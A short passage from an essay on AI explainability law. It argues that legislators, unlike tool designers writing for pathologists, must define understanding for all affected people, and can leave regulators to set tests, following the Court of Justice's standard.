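A specialised vocabulary can be written for a known group of readers. Innani and colleagues can ask what a pathologist understands because nearly everyone who uses these tools is a pathologist or works with one. A law has to cover pathologists, patients and people refused loans, so legislators can't define understanding by one profession's knowledge. They can require that the affected person be able to understand the explanation, as the Court of Justice did, and let medical or financial regulators decide how to test that understanding.
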